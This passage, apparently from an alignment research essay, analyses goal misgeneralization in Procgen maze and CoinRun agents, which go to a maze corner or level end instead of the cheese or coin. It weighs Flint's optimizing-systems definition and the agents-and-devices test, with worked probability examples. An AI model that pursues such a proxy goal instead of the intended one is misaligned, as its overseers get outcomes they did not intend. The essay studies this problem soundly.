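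These accuracies come from the same data that Brown and Young used to fit the method, but overfitting seems to be a small problem. The average prediction error, measured as a divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, was 0.1513 on the fitted data and 0.1532 on training histories held out from the fit. Assigning equal probability to all three outcomes gave an error of 0.3679. The method also predicted two-stage agents fairly well when fitted only to one-stage agents.

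Using only the last stage of an agent's training lowers prediction accuracy by 7 to 10 points, so the earlier stages matter. Knowing the order of the stages adds only about half a point, so for most predictions it is enough to know which objects the agent trained on.

### Why shape won in one maze and colour in another

In Brown and Young's tests, agents generally followed the shape of their training object more than its colour. Brown and Young point to earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape. That tendency alone can't explain why their results differ from those of the yellow-line test, because Langosco's network was also convolutional.

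Image size may be one reason. In the largest Procgen mazes, an object that is still visible after the image is shrunk covers one to four pixels, too few to show much of a shape, whereas each of Brown and Young's objects had a 16×16-pixel square. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found the preference for the yellow gem in 5×5 mazes, where the shapes were easy to see, so small images aren't the whole explanation.

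The colours may matter more. On a black background, a red line disappears from the green channel while a yellow gem stays visible, so any network that relies on green is more likely to go to the gem. Brown and Young's floor can't have been black, because black objects had to show up on it. If it was white, red and blue crosses would both appear in the green channel as dark crosses on a light floor. A network that used that channel and was trained to reach one cross would also go to the other, and so would seem to follow shape. In both experiments, the agent would be going to whatever looked most like its training object in the channel it used.

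The choice of objects also affects the result. The original test compared one pair of shapes and one pair of colours, while Brown and Young averaged over many. Crosses had by far the strongest influence on their agents, and black had the weakest of the trained colours, probably because the walls were black too. Both effects shift the average towards shape. Some agents were exceptions, including one trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

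The networks and the length of training also differed. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than any single agent's preferences. Nobody has varied these features of the design one at a time. Repeating Brown and Young's tests with a different floor colour would be an easy way to start.

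## Whether reliable arrival shows a goal

Researchers describe these policies as pursuing goals largely because their runs keep ending in the same places. A ball in a valley also keeps ending in the same place, but few people would say it has a goal. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of target states from a much larger basin of states, and recovers if disturbed on the way. This definition covers the ball and may cover the policies.

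### The size of the target set

In the largest mazes, the top-right 5×5 block contains at most about 5 percent of the open squares, but in a 3×3 or 5×5 maze it contains all of them. Mini and colleagues found that the mouse also stops in other places. Nobody has published how often runs end on each square, so the size of the real target set is unknown.

A CoinRun player that reaches a solid end wall stays close to it. But enemies elsewhere in the level keep moving, so the game still passes through many different states. The target set is small only if we define it by the player's position alone.

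### The size of the basin

In one maze in the published action maps, the policy seems to end up at the top right from many of the squares. Nobody has counted those squares, or done the same count for a random sample of mazes.

The best evidence that the corner usually has a large basin comes from the grid game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The mouse starts on a random square in that game, so the policies that neglected the cheese could not have scored well on reaching the corner if only a few starting squares led to it. But that score doesn't show whether the mouse stays in the corner.

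CoinRun provides almost no such evidence because the player always starts at the far left. A run that reaches the end shows that the states along its path can lead there, but not whether the ledges and pits that the player never visits can too.

### Pushing the agent in mid-run

No one seems to have published a test in which a CoinRun or maze agent is moved partway through a run. This matters less for the maze, because an action map already covers every square the mouse could be moved to.

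Both policies also sample their actions at random, so every run includes small disturbances, such as an occasional step backwards. In runs that reach the end, the policy has recovered from these. But the same missteps happened throughout training, whereas an outside push could put the player in a state that was rare in training.

Research on other agents suggests that this difference can be large. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots. They let one agent start a run, then handed the robot to another partway through. They made the switch only at states from the first agent's best runs, so they knew a capable agent could continue from there.

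On the humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO failed in 3.9 percent of ordinary tests, but in 81.6 percent of tests where they took over from another PPO agent. Each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in its own posture, and often couldn't recover when it started from another agent's posture. On a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, PPO agents failed in only about 4 percent of takeovers.

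A policy can therefore arrive reliably from its usual start but from few other states. The comparison with the robots is probably too pessimistic for the mazes, because a mouse can't fall over and its network trained on 100,000 layouts, while each robot trained in one fixed environment. It is more worrying for CoinRun, where a badly placed player may die.

*Bad Habits* (2023) offers a general explanation for such failures. An agent that follows the same routes throughout training can learn to rely on coincidences that hold only along those routes. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of a changed environment, because here only the agent's path through the environment changes. The maze mouse started every training run at the bottom left, so some of its tendency to go to the corner could be such a habit.

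*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes two suitable tests. In the first, a trained agent plays for a while, the researchers take several random actions on its behalf, and then the agent regains control. In the second, the researchers change the state of the game directly. They did this in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns reward by filling in line segments. When they filled in one segment beforehand, the agent's reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been, even though the level was slightly closer to completion.

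*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more systematic test in BabyAI, a game with several rooms. The researchers ran an agent 100 times to find which rooms it could reach, then started the agent they were testing from ten random positions in each. The same procedure would work in CoinRun if sections of a level replaced the rooms.

### Does the definition let in too much?

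Flint doesn't specify how small the target set must be or how much larger the basin must be, so an observer can make many systems qualify by choosing the sets to fit. One critic noted that adding irrelevant variables that always return to zero makes the basin as large as one likes without enlarging the target set. An observer can also choose the target after the run. *Defining optimization*, a summary of open problems in the theory of agents, warns that one could call the exact outcome of any process its optimization target.

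A partial remedy is to name the target beforehand and compare the policy with chance. If we ignore the cheese, a mouse that moves at random with no preferred direction spends equal time on every open square in the long run. In the largest mazes, it would be in the top-right block at most 5 percent of the time. A policy that kept the mouse there 90 percent of the time would have it there about 18 times as often as chance. This ratio measures how strongly the policy optimizes for the stated target, without requiring a cutoff for "small".

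A second objection is that any simple system with an attractor qualifies as an optimizing system. *Defining optimization* accepts this and treats agents as a more interesting class within the optimizing systems. On that view, the definition can be correct but give no information about whether a policy has a goal.

Another critic of Flint argued that his account leaves out learning, because an agent can steer many environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The Procgen policies partly meet this stricter condition, since they find their way through levels they have never seen. But they don't keep learning during a run, and they have no memory of what happened earlier in it.

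The maze network is also easier to redirect to a new target than the ball is. When Mini and colleagues changed one activation, the mouse often went to a place they had chosen, though the edit sometimes failed. This favours describing the network as having an internal target.

### Pressing right and avoiding obstacles

In CoinRun, the strongest objection is that a very simple rule may be enough to produce reliable arrival. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) summarize the policy as moving as far right as possible. A script that did little more than press right took a randomly placed coin in over half of all levels, so it must often have travelled far into them. Nobody has reported how often the script reached the end, which we would need to know to assess this objection.

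The usual reply is that the trained agent also avoids what would kill it. Rohin Shah of DeepMind commented on the post that the agent "still competently avoids obstacles and enemies". Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the Procgen paper, commented that the agent was clearly better described as trying to get to the end of the level than as trying to get the coin.

Avoiding obstacles shows that the layout alone doesn't explain why the agent reaches the end of the level. It is weaker evidence for a goal, because a few reflexes could produce it: jump before a saw, jump at a chasm, and otherwise go right. Distinguishing a goal from reflexes would require levels where the agent has to go a long way left before it can get further right, and ordinary CoinRun levels hardly test this.

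Adam Shimi, another commenter, observed that getting to the top-right corner seems much more complex than always moving right. In a 3×3 maze, the route from the start to the corner only goes up and right, but in a large maze it nearly always goes left or down in places, and a mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck there. Reliably reaching the corner of a large maze is therefore better evidence of a goal than reliably reaching the end of a CoinRun level.

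### The agents-and-devices test

Langosco and colleagues use a different criterion in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, taken from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). *Agents and Devices* calls a system a device if a rule mapping observations to actions describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. The terms build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and desires.

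Let τ be a path, meaning the sequence of states and actions in a run. Let *R* be a possible reward function (a goal), *d* a possible device, and η the weight that each has before anyone sees the path. The two mixtures are

p_agt(τ) = sum of p_agt(τ | *R*) · η_agt(*R*) over all goals *R*

p_dev(τ) = sum of p_dev(τ | *d*) · η_dev(*d*) over all devices *d*.

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

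P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Under this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average over its paths there. Each possible goal's share of p_agt measures how well that goal explains the path, so the same calculation also ranks the goals.

To calculate p_agt(τ | *R*), the test assumes that an agent takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, then averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. With four actions and one best action at each step, a path of ten best actions has probability 1/11. If one of the ten is a mistake, the probability drops to 1/330. Direct routes are therefore strong evidence of a goal.

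Orseau and colleagues tried the test on hand-chosen paths in a small grid with four balloons as possible goals. They report negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation. For a path straight to a balloon, the agent mixture scored 11.31 and the device mixture 18.16. For a path that followed the walls, the agent mixture scored 45.55 and the device mixture 20.09, because the rule "turn when a wall is ahead" explains that path better than any of the four goals.

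A system doesn't need to plan or remember anything to count as an agent under this test. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network that plays Go by reacting to the current board. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of that network than a list of its weights. The Procgen policies are reactive in the same way, so their lack of memory doesn't rule them out as agents.

### The gridworld results

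Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of path on a 20×20 grid:

| Kind of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing policy, the path is e^(30 − 14.1) = e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The posterior probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + e^−15.9), which is above 0.9999. For the capability failure, the rounded scores give a posterior probability of 1 / (1 + e^3) = 0.047. The table has 0.0674, and rounding in the scores could explain the difference.

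The capability failure counts as a device only by a narrow margin. Its path was up to 50 random moves, unless it happened to cross the route the policy had supposedly memorized. Fifty random choices among four directions score 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, almost exactly the device score. So neither mixture explains the path better than guessing, and the agent mixture is slightly worse.

The researchers generated these paths with fixed rules designed to imitate what they had seen their trained agents do, so none of the paths came from a trained network. For goal misgeneralization, the rule took the shortest path from a random square to the goal's old position. That assumes perfect navigation and a basin covering the whole grid, which nobody has established for the trained maze networks. The results show that the test can separate a direct walk to the wrong place from random wandering, but not how it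 would classify the CoinRun or maze policies.

### The open end wall under both tests

When someone makes the end wall permeable, the CoinRun policy runs through it and no longer ends up in the small set of states beside the wall. By Flint's definition, the system had that set as its target and failed to keep it when the wall changed.

The target might instead be to get as far right as possible, but that is not a set of states. Critics of Flint raised the same problem with the goal of travelling as fast as possible, and suggested ranking states by a utility function instead. Ranking states by how far right the agent is fits the runs with both kinds of wall.

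The result of the agents-and-devices test depends on which goals and devices it considers. Suppose a policy with four actions starts on square 1 of a flat corridor of 31 squares, with a permeable wall on square 22, and goes right 30 times. The possible goals are the 31 squares, all equally likely. Every move is the best one for reaching square 31, so the path has a probability of 1/31 under that goal. Multiplying by the goal's prior weight of 1/31 gives 0.00104, and the other goals raise the total to about 0.00106. The path is about a trillion times less probable under the goal of stopping just before the wall than under the goal of reaching square 31, because the last ten moves would all be mistakes.

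For the devices, suppose that each one chooses its action according to what is directly ahead, and that all such rules are equally likely. The policy sees open floor 29 times and the wall once. The formula that Orseau and colleagues use then gives

p_dev = 6 / (30 × 31 × 32) × 1/4 = 0.00005.

The posterior probability of an agent is 0.95, although the policy in this example does nothing except go right.

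If we instead use four simpler devices, each of which always prefers a single direction and makes occasional mistakes, as the agents do, the device probability becomes 1/4 × 1/31 = 0.0081, and the posterior probability of an agent falls to 0.12. The two calculations use the same path and differ only in the list of devices.

Obstacles would shift the result back towards an agent. A rule of always going right explains a jump over a saw badly, while a goal further right explains it well if jumping is the best move. A device that responds to its surroundings can also explain the jump, but that explanation loses a factor of four the first time the device meets each new kind of situation. The total loss depends on what the device can observe. If it can't distinguish one danger from another, a single entry in its rule covers them all, and the factor is lost only once.

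The choice of goals matters as much as the choice of devices. In one path that Orseau and colleagues tested, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device mixture scored 64.49. The agent mixture scored 30.30 when it allowed changes of goal and 92.14 when it did not, which reversed the classification. Langosco and colleagues did not allow such changes. They also acknowledge that useful prior weights for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

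Orseau and colleagues intended the result to depend on the observer, and call it a subjective probability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal workings. The corridor example supports the more limited conclusion that observers with different lists can disagree about whether the policy is an agent, but that the result will count heavily against the wall as the policy's goal for any list that includes the squares beyond the wall.

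Later researchers have developed other measures. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grids, and describes experiments that use more complex environments and also examine a policy's internal workings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives algorithms for scoring how strongly a policy is directed at a given utility function.

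The agents-and-devices test would be practical to try on a trained network in the Procgen maze, because the maze has few possible goal squares and a single route to each. But the test would evaluate each path separately, so it could classify the *n* = 5 network as an agent both when the mouse walks to the cheese and when it walks to the corner, without showing whether the network has one goal or two.
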